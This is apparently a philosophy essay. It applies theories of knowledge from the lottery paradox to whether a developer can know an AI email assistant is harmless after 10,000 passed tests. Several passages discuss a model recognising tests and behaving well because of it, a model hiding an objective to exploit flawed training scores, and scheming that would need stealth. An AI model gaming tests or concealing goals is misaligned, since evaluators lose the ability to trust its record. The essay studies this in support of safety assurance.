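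You could find the prior for the coins by looking in the bag, but nobody knows what proportion of assistants trained like this one fail once in a million tasks. To know more than a failure rate, the developer would need some other reason to think such assistants are rare, perhaps based on what she knows about how this one works.

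## Explanation and evidence about how the model works

The accounts so far judge Anna's belief by how easily ticket 54 could have won, how normal a win would be, or how probable a win was. Explanationists ask why she holds the belief. On their view, you know a claim only if its truth plays a central part in explaining why you believe it. The idea goes back to Alan Goldman, who wrote in 1984 that a belief's truth must enter prominently into the best explanation of why somebody holds it. Its leading defenders today are Bogardus and Perrin, who argue for it in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True* (2020).

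### Why Anna believes that she will lose

On Friday, Anna bases her belief that ticket 54 will lose on the number of tickets and a calculation of the odds. The fact that it will lose plays no part in her belief, so she doesn't know it. On Sunday, she bases her belief on the winning number in the newspaper, which printed that number because it came up in the draw. Her belief now traces back to the fact that the ticket lost.

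Zhao argues that explanationism also handles the lotteries that caused trouble for the sensitivity and safety conditions. Kattie's machine would have paid her at once if she had won, and Jimmy's lottery company was never going to pay anybody, but neither fact explains why they believe that they won't get a prize. Like Anna, they rely on the odds. Cindy believes only that she is unlikely to win, and she does know this, because the design of the lottery makes a win unlikely and explains why she thinks so.

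Bogardus and Perrin adapt a test from the philosopher of science Michael Strevens to decide whether truth plays a central part in explaining a belief. They take all the facts that help explain why someone holds the belief and remove as much detail as they can without ruining the explanation. The person knows only if the truth of the belief is among the facts that remain. Suppose a clock stopped at 8:22 this morning and you happen to look at it at 8:22 this evening. You correctly believe that it is 8:22, but the clock shows that time because of when it stopped. The present time isn't needed to explain your belief, so you don't know what time it is.

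The test concerns only what actually happened. Suppose a woman reads 8:22 from an extremely accurate clock that is working normally, but a speck of radioactive material nearby could decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. She could easily have looked a minute later, after the clock froze, and been wrong. Her belief therefore fails the safety condition, and Bogardus and Perrin argue that it also fails the sensitivity condition. They think she obviously knows the time, since the clock shows 8:22 because it is 8:22. If they are right, a developer could learn something from tests that might easily have malfunctioned, as long as the tests worked this time.

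### Barns, nails and Tom's father

A belief often has more than one possible explanation. In a well-known example, a driver passes through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. If there were only one fake for miles around, she would believe she was looking at a barn because she was looking at one. Bogardus and Perrin suggest that as the number of fakes grows, a different explanation becomes the better one, namely that she is in a district full of things that look like barns. They compare this to a car that gets a puncture after a lorry has spilled nails and screws on the road. One particular nail caused the puncture, but any of the others would have done the same, so we explain the puncture by the spill. Philosophers disagree about whether the driver knows she is looking at a barn, and Bogardus and Perrin think this is because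 the second explanation seems better to some than to others.

Bogardus and Perrin (2023) reply to several critics in *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections*. Gualtiero Piccinini imagines that one person reports that the rat is on the vat, a second mishears this as "the cat is on the mat" and passes it on, and a third mishears that as the original message. Bogardus and Perrin answer that if the two listeners always undo each other's mistakes, the third person knows where the rat is, just as a photograph can show a scene correctly after two reversals of tone. If the mistakes are random, he doesn't know, because he would have been just as likely to form this belief whatever the first person had reported. Dario Mortini objects that explanationism breaks closure. He argues that, on this view, the driver could know that this object is a barn, since she believes it because the object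 is one, but not that there is a barn on the hill, since the surrounding fakes explain that belief. Bogardus and Perrin deny that their view has this consequence.

Zhao considers a harder case. Little Tom asks whether his father's lottery ticket has won. His father checks and finds that it has lost but, not wanting to disappoint Tom, says only that the chance of winning was very low. Tom concludes that the ticket has lost. He seems to know this no better than Anna did on Friday, yet the ticket's losing helps to explain why his father mentioned the odds. Zhao replies that the loss isn't a prominent explanation of Tom's belief. The remark about the odds explains the belief most directly, and the father's wish to spare Tom largely explains the remark. By contrast, only the draw explains the newspaper's report.

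This relies heavily on the word "prominent". An editor's wish to print the correct result also helps explain the newspaper's report, and by Strevens's test the ticket's losing seems to make a difference to what Tom's father tells him. An explanationist might do better to require that the truth explain the evidence the believer reasons from. The ticket's losing explains why Tom heard about the odds, but not why the odds were long. A regulator could be in Tom's position. If a developer has learned that the assistant is harmless by studying its inner workings, but tells the regulator only that it passed 10,000 tests, a regulator who believes it harmless is reasoning only from the passes.

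### Tomorrow's sunrise

The most obvious problem for explanationism is knowledge of the future. Roger White objects that even if the sun does rise tomorrow, this won't explain why he believes today that it will. Bogardus and Perrin answer in four steps:

1. You believe that the sun rises every day because you have seen it rise many times.
2. You have seen it rise many times because it rises every day.
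3. So you believe that it rises every day because it does, and therefore you know it.
4. You deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow. In a sound argument the conclusion is already present in the premises, and a person who grasps the argument sees it there, as someone who finishes a jigsaw sees the picture. So you believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because it is true.

Zhao uses the same steps to distinguish Sosa's rubbish chute from the lottery. The general truth that bags normally reach the basement explains why earlier bags did, and it entails that this bag will too if nothing abnormal happens. Anna's premise that her chance of winning is one in a million doesn't entail that ticket 54 will lose, so the fact that it will lose doesn't help explain her belief.

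The fourth step is open to doubt. *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025) presents two counterexamples that involve knowledge by deduction, and if explanationism has trouble with deduction, it also has trouble with all knowledge of the future that depends on deduction. The word "normally" is another problem. The man with the rubbish bag can deduce that it will arrive only if he knows that it won't snag, and if one bag in 10,000 does snag, "it won't snag" looks like a lottery proposition. In a similar case, Bogardus and Perrin accept the weaker conclusion that an employee whose boss promises her a raise knows only that she will get it unless something strange happens. But an explanationist seems to need something like Smith's theory of normality to explain why a snagged bag is strange and a winning ticket is not.

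A general truth may not always pass Strevens's test, either. Bogardus and Perrin follow Jenkins in holding that you can know that all emeralds are green after seeing a few, because the general truth explains why those few were green. But "nearly all emeralds are green" would explain their colour almost as well, and if we make the explanation as general as we can, it no longer includes the claim about all emeralds. Our confidence about the rest comes from understanding what makes emeralds green, which a handful of observations can't replace. Traces of chromium or vanadium give the stone its colour, and jewellers don't call it an emerald without that colour.

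### Evidence about this taxi

Lawyers who distrust statistics often ask for "individualised" evidence, and Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposes that what they want is evidence with a causal connection to the fact in question. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. Red Cab runs six of the ten taxis in town and Green Cab runs the others. This makes it 60 per cent probable that the taxi belonged to Red Cab, but the proportion neither helped to cause the accident nor resulted from it. Other evidence would be connected to the accident in one of three ways:

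- A witness thought that the taxi looked red. If it was red, that would explain why it looked red to him.
- Red Cab gave a party for its drivers that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of them caused an accident.
- A red taxi with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, shortly afterwards. His drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Statistical evidence can be individualised in this sense. Suppose a rejected job applicant alleges racial discrimination and shows that the racial make-up of the employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. The figures suggest that the employer intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain both the figures and the rejection.

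Thomson connects this to lotteries. Alfred knows only that Bert holds five of a hundred tickets, so he doesn't know that Bert will lose. Alice knows that the seller tore up the stub of Bertha's only ticket and that the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs. Thomson thinks it much more plausible that Alice knows Bertha will lose, because her reason guarantees it. Jimmy's ticket could not win either, but he didn't know that, and the company's plan was not his reason for believing that he would lose.

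Alice's case does not fit the explanationist slogan neatly, because her belief that Bertha will lose comes from the torn stub, and Bertha loses only later. Goldman eventually widened his theory to allow for such cases, requiring only that whatever explains the belief also explains the fact. Bogardus and Perrin prefer to keep the original idea. The wider version is more useful to a developer because it covers evidence about what caused a model to be as it is.

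### Is the best explanation enough to justify a belief?

Explanationists about justification ask whether a belief's truth would explain the evidence, whereas Smith asked whether its falsity would need explaining. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* defends the explanationist approach against Smith's, and Belkoniene develops a version of it in *Rational Understanding*. On that version, if a claim is part of some explanation you have for your evidence, you are justified in believing it if and only if it is part of the best one. A better explanation accounts for more of the evidence or makes fewer assumptions.

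On this theory we are justified in believing the witness who saw Joe climb the fence, because his climbing it is part of the best explanation of her testimony. His being a gatecrasher would not explain why 99 of the 100 people there were gatecrashers. The theory also avoids two awkward results of Smith's theory. After 100 heads in a row, the best explanation is that the coin is double-headed, so we may believe outright that it is. And the figure of 98 per cent doesn't support the false claim that climate change threatens the bark beetle, because the claim doesn't explain the figure.

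Belkoniene admits that the simplest version of the theory gives probabilities no weight, although some cases suggest that they matter. The revised version links how good an explanation is to how much truth we can expect it to contain. The email assistant shows why a revision is needed. "It never forwards confidential documents" is a simpler explanation of 10,000 passes than "it forwards them in one task in a million". If simplicity were enough, the developer could believe the first explanation outright, even though the passes are hardly better evidence for it than for the second.

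### What explains the 10,000 passes

Suppose the assistant is harmless and the developer believes this because it passed all 10,000 tests. Whether she knows it depends on what explains the passes. One explanation is that the assistant has no tendency to forward documents, but a low failure rate, such as one in 100,000, explains the passes nearly as well. Under Strevens's test, the explanation includes the low rate but not the complete absence of the tendency. An assistant that failed once in a thousand tasks would almost never pass all 10,000 tests, so a much higher rate would not explain the passes. The developer can therefore know that the failure rate is low but not that the tendency is absent, which agrees with Goodman and Salow's theory. Explanationism reaches this result without a prior or threshold, but it doesn't provide an exact bound on the rate.

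The assistant could also have a strong tendency and still have passed, either because the firm's staff never wrote the kind of task that brings it out or because the assistant recognised the tests and behaved well as a result.

It is harder to say whether the developer knows the assistant is harmless if, had it been dangerous, it would have recognised the tests and passed them anyway. Bogardus and Perrin argue that an explanation can hold even when something else would have produced the same result. If one gunman kills a man just before a second fires at him, the first shot explains the death, although the man would have died without it. By analogy, the assistant's harmlessness explains why it passed, and the developer knows it is harmless. But she also resembles the driver who sees a real barn among many fakes. If many dangerous models would pass these tests, perhaps the best explanation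 of the passes is that the tests are easy for such models to pass. Explanationists have no clear rule for deciding which comparison is right.

Even if the developer knows that the model is not dangerous, she may be unable to show it. Bogardus and Perrin say that whether truth explains a belief is an objective matter, and that someone can know something without being able to prove that she knows it. Such knowledge is little use to a regulator, who needs reasons to rule out the rival explanations.

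### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model, so its findings resemble the witness's report that the taxi looked red. If the assistant tends to leak documents, something in its weights produces that tendency, and a researcher may be able to detect its effects before any document leaks.

In the 2025 trial by Marks and colleagues, the hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that had shaped the model's training. The three teams that found it could examine both the model's internals and its training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. Access of this kind can therefore reveal what conversation doesn't, but a trial with four teams and one model can't establish how often. The teams also knew that there was something to find. If a team examines an ordinary model and finds nothing, the model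 has another clean record, and the value of that record depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one. In AuditBench, the most helpful tool for the AI auditor worked with texts that the model wrote, not with its internals.

Interpretability can also address the rival explanation that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. In many of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model connected its awareness of a test to a particular choice. Where the model behaved well in those cases, nobody can assume that the test had nothing to do with it.

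Such readings are partly statistical. A researcher typically learns what a pattern of activity means by seeing which behaviour accompanies it in known examples, and then relies on that association in a new model. But the state of this particular model caused the reading, so the reading is not equivalent to the proportion of red taxis. Similarly, a witness can tell us about this taxi even if we know how often he mistakes colours. The absence of a pattern is weaker evidence, since the model may represent the same tendency in a way that the researcher has never seen.

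### Records of training

Training records are more like the party at Red Cab, because they concern possible causes of a tendency. Suppose the developer searches the assistant's training examples and finds several hundred replies that copy in people from outside the firm. She has found a likely cause of leaks, and can remove those examples and retrain the assistant.

How a model was trained also affects how much an audit can show. In AuditBench, the best tool helped much more with models that had learned their flaws from documents than with some that had learned them from example conversations. A developer who knows how her model was trained can therefore better judge whether an audit would have caught a flaw. But the researchers planted these flaws deliberately, and developers worry mostly about flaws that nobody intended.

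Good records show which examples went into training, but not what the model learned from them, so they do not guarantee a harmless model the way the torn stub guarantees that Bertha will lose. To conclude that a set of examples produces no dangerous tendency, the developer has to rely on how other models trained on similar examples turned out. If the same examples sometimes produce a dangerous model and sometimes a harmless one, depending on the random start, that conclusion is purely statistical.

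### Inability and proof

Arguments from inability appeal to explanationists because an inability would explain a model's good behaviour both in tests and in actual use. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has this form. If a model lacks the stealth that harmful scheming requires, it doesn't matter whether it recognises tests. But the evidence for the inability was a set of low test scores, which Barrett and colleagues found only weakly support a claim about actual use. The argument is therefore partly statistical, because it generalises from scores on sampled tasks.

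The email assistant can forward documents, but the firm can take that ability away by putting a short program between the assistant and the mail server that blocks every message to an outside address. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program always behaves as specified, could then establish that no such message gets past the program. Like the torn stub, the verified program would make the harm impossible by that route, whatever the assistant was inclined to do.

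No feasible amount of testing could provide a similar guarantee about the assistant itself. As Wu and colleagues concluded, a guarantee about every input requires knowledge of how the system is connected to its tasks. The author of a short program has this knowledge because she can read every line, but nobody can read the assistant's weights that way.

The proof involves no statistics, but the developer also has to know that the firm installed the program she verified and that every message passes through it. If documents can leave through calendar invitations, the proof doesn't cover them. Where it does apply, it supports part of the deployment claim but not the absence claim, because the assistant may still have the tendency. If the firm later removes the program so that staff can write to customers, the developer will again have only the tests and whatever she knows about how the assistant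 works.

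## Whether assertion and decision need knowledge, and whether stakes raise the standard

Suppose the developer has good reason to think the assistant will almost certainly leak nothing, but doesn't know that it won't. Many philosophers think her lack of knowledge matters, because they think people should say, and act on, only what they know. It may seem not to matter, since she can still tell the firm how probable a leak is, and the firm can weigh that against the benefits.

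### "Your ticket lost"

Anna has a ticket in a lottery that has been drawn, but neither she nor her friend Carol has heard the result. Carol works out the odds and says, "Your ticket lost." Anna will assume that Carol has seen the winning number, and she can fairly complain when she finds out that Carol hasn't. Hawthorne, following Williamson, explains this by a rule that one should assert only what one knows. Hill and Schechter find three arguments in his book for the conclusion that we don't know lottery propositions, one of which relies on this rule. The argument is that people are unwilling to say outright that a ticket will lose, and the best explanation is that they realise they don't know it.

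Another argument concerns decisions. It would be foolish for Anna to sell her ticket for a penny on the ground that it will lose. Hawthorne thinks this reasoning fails because she doesn't know that the ticket will lose. He holds that one may use a claim as a premise in deciding what to do if and only if one knows it. Since Anna can't use the claim that her ticket will lose as a premise here, she doesn't know it.

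The remaining argument depends on the word "chance". Hawthorne holds that, for a given person, there is a chance that something is true exactly when it is consistent with everything she knows. There is clearly a chance that Anna will win, so she doesn't know that she won't.

### Hill and Schechter's replies

Hill and Schechter think the rule that one should assert only what one knows is too strict. If someone has good reason to believe what she says and it turns out to be false, we don't usually accuse her of speaking improperly. Williamson answers that such speakers reasonably think they know, so we excuse them. Hill and Schechter reply that a rule requiring only justified belief would explain these cases without a separate appeal to excuses.

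Hill and Schechter also deny that people avoid asserting lottery propositions. Suppose Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wonders whether to factor in his lottery ticket. His friend Jerry tells him to get serious, because they both know he isn't going to win. This sounds natural. But if Mary is deciding whether to sell her ticket for a penny, it would be wrong for her friend Carol to tell her that it will lose. Hill and Schechter explain the difference by a principle in the spirit of Paul Grice's work on conversation as a form of cooperation. When we assert something, we suggest that nothing else we have reason to believe on the matter is more relevant to our listener's needs. Mary needs to hear that she has a small chance of winning, so Carol would mislead her by saying only that she will lose, even if Carol knows it.

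This explanation works well for Mary but less well for Anna, who is not deciding anything when Carol tells her that her ticket lost. Carol's remark still seems improper, perhaps because it suggests that she has heard the result. Hill and Schechter could say that Carol should have given her grounds, but a rule about justified belief does not require that.

On decisions, they give the example of Jill, who sees a man in Providence who looks exactly like Jack and smiles broadly when she waves. She would say she knows that Jack is not in New York today, but she wouldn't bet her children's lives on it, and nobody would want her to. So someone may know something and still be wrong to rely on it for some purposes.

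They suggest that we treat very high probabilities as certainties to save effort, and that this is reasonable when we can see in advance that it won't change the decision. Dan can ignore his ticket because the chance of winning makes almost no difference to whether he can afford a boat, but Mary can't ignore hers because even a tiny chance of a large prize is worth more than a penny.

They think the argument from chance uses the word "chance" in two senses. A chance of winning can be a possibility that one's knowledge doesn't exclude, or it can be a probability, such as one in a million. Anna clearly has a chance in the second sense, but saying she has one in the first sense assumes that she doesn't know she will lose, which the argument was meant to prove.

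If Hill and Schechter are right, whether the developer tells the firm what it needs for its decision matters more than whether she knows that the assistant won't leak. A firm about to give the assistant access to its confidential archive needs the test results and the bound on the failure rate. Hawthorne's rule leads to much the same advice, because the developer may know the bound without knowing that the assistant won't leak.

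### Standards that depend on the speaker

Contextualists hold that the standard for "knowing" varies with the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) gives Stewart Cohen's example of Mary and John, who are considering a flight and have to meet an important business contact in Chicago. They overhear a passenger called Smith say he knows from his itinerary that the flight stops there. Mary points out that the itinerary could contain a misprint, and she and John agree that Smith doesn't really know. Cohen thinks Smith and Mary both speak truly, because Mary is applying a higher standard.

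Contextualists disagree about what raises the standard for knowledge. For Cohen, a person's reasons must be good enough to rule out the possibilities of error that are salient to the speaker. David Lewis held that to know something is to have evidence that eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we may properly ignore. We can't ignore a possibility while we are attending to it, so we tend to lose knowledge when we examine it. Keith DeRose connects the standard with sensitivity. According to *DeRose on Lotteries* (Baumann 2020), he holds that we tend to deny that people know something when they would have believed it even if it were false.

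Salience alone doesn't explain our judgments about lotteries. As Baumann points out in his earlier paper, we can keep the risk of a misprint in mind and still think that someone like Anna learns from the newspaper that she has lost. DeRose's account handles this case better, because Anna's belief on Sunday was sensitive.

A common objection to all these views is that they imply speakers misunderstand their own words. When Mary says that Smith doesn't know, she thinks she is contradicting him. Contextualists reply that the same thing happens with "flat". A careful speaker can make us doubt that Kansas is flat by pointing out small rises, and we may not notice that the standard has changed. But once someone explains that one of us meant "without mountains" and the other "without any hills at all", we quickly agree that we were both right. Many people still feel that Mary and Smith disagree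 after hearing the contextualist explanation. Cohen suggests that we resist it because we value knowledge more than flatness. That might explain why the theory disappoints us, but not why we fail to recognise what we mean.

Suppose the developer tells a furniture company that she knows the assistant won't leak its documents. A biological laboratory, whose documents describe how to make a pathogen more infectious, is considering the same assistant. Its safety officer says that the developer doesn't know the assistant won't leak. A contextualist can say that both are right. Williamson and Hawthorne have objected that this creates a problem when information moves from one conversation to another. If the furniture company tells the laboratory that "the developer knows it won't leak", the words may be true in the first conversation and false in the second.

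Hawthorne's objection, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that contextualism fits badly with the rule that people should assert only what they know. Whether the developer spoke properly to the furniture company depends on her situation, not the safety officer's. So the safety officer, applying his own standard for knowledge, should accept that she properly asserted something she didn't know. DeRose replies that when we judge whether someone may assert something, we should apply the standard of her conversation. The reviewer thinks this misses the point, because Hawthorne's claim is about which sentences are true when the officer says them, not which ones he would choose to say.

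### Standards that depend on what is at stake

Other philosophers keep the meaning of "know" fixed but hold that whether someone knows something depends on that person's situation. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026), you believe that one of the sandwiches you are serving contains no nuts. Then you learn that a guest has a peanut allergy. Your evidence about the sandwich has not changed, but on this view you may no longer be justified in your belief, and so may no longer know that it is true.

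Hawthorne favours a view of this kind, which he calls sensitive moderate invariantism, and Jason Stanley defended another in his 2005 book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*. On such a view, Smith may know that the flight stops in Chicago while Mary and John, who have read the same itinerary, don't, because only they have an important meeting there. The view handles Anna's penny sale well, since she can't take losing for granted when somebody offers to buy her ticket. It explains less when she has nothing to decide. For such cases, Hawthorne relies mainly on the idea that merely attending to the possibility of winning can destroy knowledge.

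Weatherson (2017), in *Interest-Relative Invariantism*, gives two arguments for the view that higher stakes raise the standard for knowledge, one of which appeals to cases. Ankita and Bojan have written identical essays, and each has checked twice for typing errors. An error would not matter to Ankita, but it would lose Bojan his scholarship. It seems that Ankita knows her essay has no errors and that Bojan should check again before he can claim to know. The experimental evidence is less clear. Participants say that Bojan has to check more times than Ankita before he knows, but they say the same about believing it or even guessing it, so they may be responding to the words "has to".

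Weatherson prefers the other argument. In it, Chika remembers reading last night that the Red Sox won. Someone offers her either a red ticket that pays a dollar if they won or a blue ticket that pays a dollar if two plus two is four. She should clearly take the blue one. But if she knows that the Red Sox won, and may take whatever she knows for granted, the red ticket is just as good. Weatherson concludes that she knew this before the offer but doesn't know it while she is choosing. On his view, you know something only if taking it for granted wouldn't change the right answer to any question you face.

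Critics object that knowledge shouldn't depend on things that have no bearing on whether a belief is true. Smith, Mary and John all have the same itinerary, so it is hard to believe that only Smith knows. Weatherson replies that interests need only determine how much evidence a person must have, and that most theories already let surprising things destroy or restore knowledge. For example, a mistaken rumour can take away your knowledge, and learning that the rumour is unreliable can give it back.

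He gives a similar answer to the objection that people could then acquire knowledge by ceasing to care. If someone has excessive doubts, a drink may remove them and let her know what her evidence supported all along. But a developer's worry about a leak from a biological laboratory isn't excessive. If only her own concerns counted, a developer who was indifferent to the victims of a leak would find it easier to know that no leak would happen. A defender of the view should therefore count the harm to others, whether or not the developer cares about it. Philosophers have also said little in detail about the notion of stakes, as Baumann (2024) notes in *What's A(t) Stake?*, which separates the stakes of events, of knowledge and of actions.

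### Ten tasks in two places

A decision maker who only multiplies each outcome's probability by its value does not need to ask what she knows. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that the developer began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After 10,000 passes, the probability that the assistant will handle the next ten similar tasks without a leak is 10,001/10,011, or about 99.9 per cent. Using the assistant for those ten tasks saves $100 of staff time. In each case, the figure for the loss from a leak is invented.

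| Where the assistant works | Loss from a leak | Average result of using it | Result if she takes "no leak" for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture company | $5,000 | gain of about $95 | gain of $100 |
| Biological laboratory | $10 million | loss of about $9,900 | gain of $100 |

For the furniture company, the average result is 0.999 × $100 − 0.001 × $5,000 = $94.90. Taking "no leak" for granted raises the figure to $100 but doesn't change the decision, so the developer meets Weatherson's condition and may know that there won't be a leak. For the laboratory, it does change the decision, so she doesn't know, even though the 10,000 passes are the same. The interest-relative view and the calculation of average results lead to the same choices, and under both the choice changes when the loss from a leak reaches about $100,000.

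By Weatherson's formula, using the assistant is worthwhile only if the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain is less than the odds against a leak, which here are about 1,000 to 1. If the ten tasks would save only two cents and a leak would cost $40, the ratio would be 2,000, and the assistant would not be worth using. On Weatherson's version, the developer would then not know that there will be no leak, even though little is at stake. On a version that considers only the size of the possible loss, she might still know.

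The approaches do differ if knowledge has a fixed standard and one may always act on what one knows. The developer would then know the same things about the laboratory as about the furniture company, and could use the assistant in both. To avoid this, one can say that she lacked knowledge in both places, or let the standard vary. One can also deny that knowledge always entitles us to act. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, rejects the idea that knowledge is the norm for decisions, and Weatherson discusses her example of a doctor who seems to know something and yet shouldn't act on it. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* explores a compromise on which the developer could know that there will be no leak, and so have a reason to use the assistant, but the danger would outweigh that reason or make acting on it reckless.

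Someone who thinks that "no leak in the next ten tasks" is a lottery proposition will say that the developer doesn't know it in either place. She can still know that a leak is improbable, reason from that, and make the same choices. But the multiplication doesn't establish the probability it uses. If the tests were unlike the laboratory's work, or the assistant recognised them as tests, they don't support the figure of 99.9 per cent, and the larger the possible loss, the more harm a mistake in that figure can do.

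Engineers already ask for more evidence when failure would be worse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the reliability of aircraft. They consider a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write its product code. Such a company has to make its own safety argument, because the stakes depend on its product, but it needs evidence about the model that only the developer has. They report that developers don't currently give customers safety cases for their models that could form part of such an argument.

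### How developers word their conclusions

Developers usually give customers and the public a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. The card's wording determines how much the developer claims. Anthropic's reports from 2026 contain flat assertions, risk ratings, and statements about what its testers found.

In June, Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold", a limit on how far a model can automate AI research. This is a flat assertion, which by Hawthorne's rule Anthropic should make only if it knows the claim is true. Its reason was that Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That supports the conclusion only if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold and the evaluations measure the right abilities.

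Ratings of risk are more common. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". In May, it concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". These are also assertions, but only that something is improbable, like Cindy's belief that she is unlikely to win. Anthropic could know them to be true without knowing that either model is harmless. The May conclusion also depends on the safeguards around the model, so it does not cover how the model would behave without them.

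The ratings don't include numbers, which limits their use for making decisions. "Low" might mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and the difference could determine whether the biological laboratory uses the assistant at all. Some of the ratings are comparisons, which help in ranking models but not in calculating an expected loss. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk, roughly the risk of harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour, as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes a similar rating for Opus 5 of "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

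In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic also wrote that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Taken literally, this means that Anthropic found none. It would be true even if the tests had missed a dangerous disposition, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to the claim that the model has no such disposition, though a hurried reader might take it that way.

A developer may also write that it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. On Hawthorne's account of possibility, this means that, for all the developer knows, the model has crossed it. The statement gives no probability, and could be appropriate whether the probability was 1 per cent or 60, so it is almost no use for calculating expected harm. But it is enough to trigger stricter safeguards if a company's policy is to apply them unless it knows that they are unnecessary. Under such a policy, if the standard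 for knowledge rises with the possible harm, the company will adopt safeguards sooner for the worst dangers, even when the evidence that a model poses them is no stronger.

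## What enters the evidence base

The expected loss from using the assistant in a biological laboratory depends on how probable a leak is, and that depends on the propositions the developer takes as given, which make up her evidence base. If she adds the claim that the assistant isn't dangerous to an evidence base that contained only her test results, she will get a very different probability that it is dangerous.

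Williamson argues in *E = K, but what about R?* that a person's total evidence is all the truths she knows and nothing else, a thesis abbreviated as E=K. The evidential probability of a claim is its probability given everything she knows. False beliefs never count as evidence, however reasonable they are, because nobody can know a falsehood. True evidence can still mislead. When somebody skilfully frames an innocent woman, the police know truths about fingerprints and witness statements that make her guilt highly probable.

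If E=K is true, whether someone knows a claim can affect its probability on their evidence. If Anna knows on Friday that ticket 54 will lose, that claim is part of her evidence. Any claim has a probability of 1 given itself, so the evidential probability that she will win is zero. If she doesn't know it, her evidence includes only the rules of the draw and the number of tickets, and the probability is still one in a million. Not everyone accepts E=K, but if it is true, much can depend on whether a developer knows the absence claim.

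### Five per cent, five in a million or zero

Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant is dangerous. It then passes all 10,000 tests, as a harmless assistant certainly would. If a dangerous one would pass them all with probability *q*, the probability that this one is dangerous is now

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

If *q* is one half, perhaps because half of all dangerous assistants would recognise the tests, the probability of danger is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. If every dangerous assistant would fail once in a thousand tasks, *q* is 0.000045 and the probability is about 5 in a million. But if the developer comes to know the absence claim, E=K adds it to her evidence and the probability of danger is zero, regardless of *q* and the 10 per cent.

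Now suppose the laboratory uses the assistant, a dangerous assistant would have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe there, and the catastrophe would cost $1 billion. The developer can also commission an audit that finds 60 per cent of the dangerous assistants that pass the tests and never raises a false alarm. The table uses these invented figures and ignores the time the assistant saves.

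| What the evidence base contains | Probability that the assistant is dangerous | Probability of a catastrophe | Most that the audit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test record, if *q* is one half | 5.3% | 0.53%, or 1 in 190 | $3.2 million |
| The test record, if *q* is 0.000045 | 5 in a million | 1 in 2 million | $300 |
| The test record and the absence claim | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The audit's value is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe multiplied by the cost of that catastrophe. In the top row, this is 0.053 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or about $3.2 million. In the bottom row, the audit has nothing to find, so its value is zero and would still be zero if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

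Adding a rate claim to the evidence has a much smaller effect. Suppose half of dangerous assistants would recognise the tests and the other half would fail once in a thousand tasks. If the developer knows that the failure rate on the stock of tasks is below one in a thousand, she can rule out the second kind. But the tests had already reduced its probability to about 2 in a million, so the total probability that the assistant is dangerous stays at 5.3 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from assistants that recognise tests, which the rate claim doesn't exclude.

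### What follows from a probability of zero

Anything the developer deduces from her evidence also has a probability of 1. If she knows all 100 premises of the earlier argument, their conjunction is certain under E=K, although the chance that they were all true was only 37 per cent. She can deduce from the absence claim that the assistant will remain harmless when the firm adds new tools, and that its failure rate on another 40,000 tests would be negligible at most. She then has no reason to run those tests, or to pay for a program that monitors the assistant's outgoing mail.

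If a later failure disproves the absence claim, the developer never knew that claim, and it was never part of her evidence. Her evidential probability of danger was above zero even when she wrote down zero, and if *q* is one half, it was about 5.3 per cent.

If 1,000 developers were in her position, about 100 would have dangerous assistants, and 50 of those assistants would pass, along with all 900 harmless ones. All 950 developers whose assistants passed would conclude that they know the absence claim and calculate that the risk is zero. If they all released their assistants to laboratories like this one, there would be about five catastrophes. Even if the 900 with harmless assistants do know, the other 50 don't, and a developer can't tell from her own test record which group she is in.

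Williamson accepts that people often can't tell what their evidence is. If the zebra at the zoo is really a painted mule, a visitor will wrongly think that "I saw a zebra" is part of his evidence. He replies that other theories have the same problem, since people also make mistakes about their own experiences. But some mistakes about evidence are easier to correct than others. A developer who is unsure whether the assistant passed a certain test can look at the log. If she is unsure whether she knows the absence claim, she has to investigate the assistant further, which she has just calculated is not worth the money.

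Williamson (2014) discusses improbable knowing, in which a person knows something although it is very improbable on her evidence that she knows it. The developer's evidential probability of danger might then be zero even though it is probable on her evidence that she doesn't know the assistant is harmless. She could therefore correctly say that the probability of danger on her evidence is zero and still give a regulator little reassurance. Williamson thinks neglecting the possibility of improbable knowing also makes some sceptical claims look more plausible than they should.

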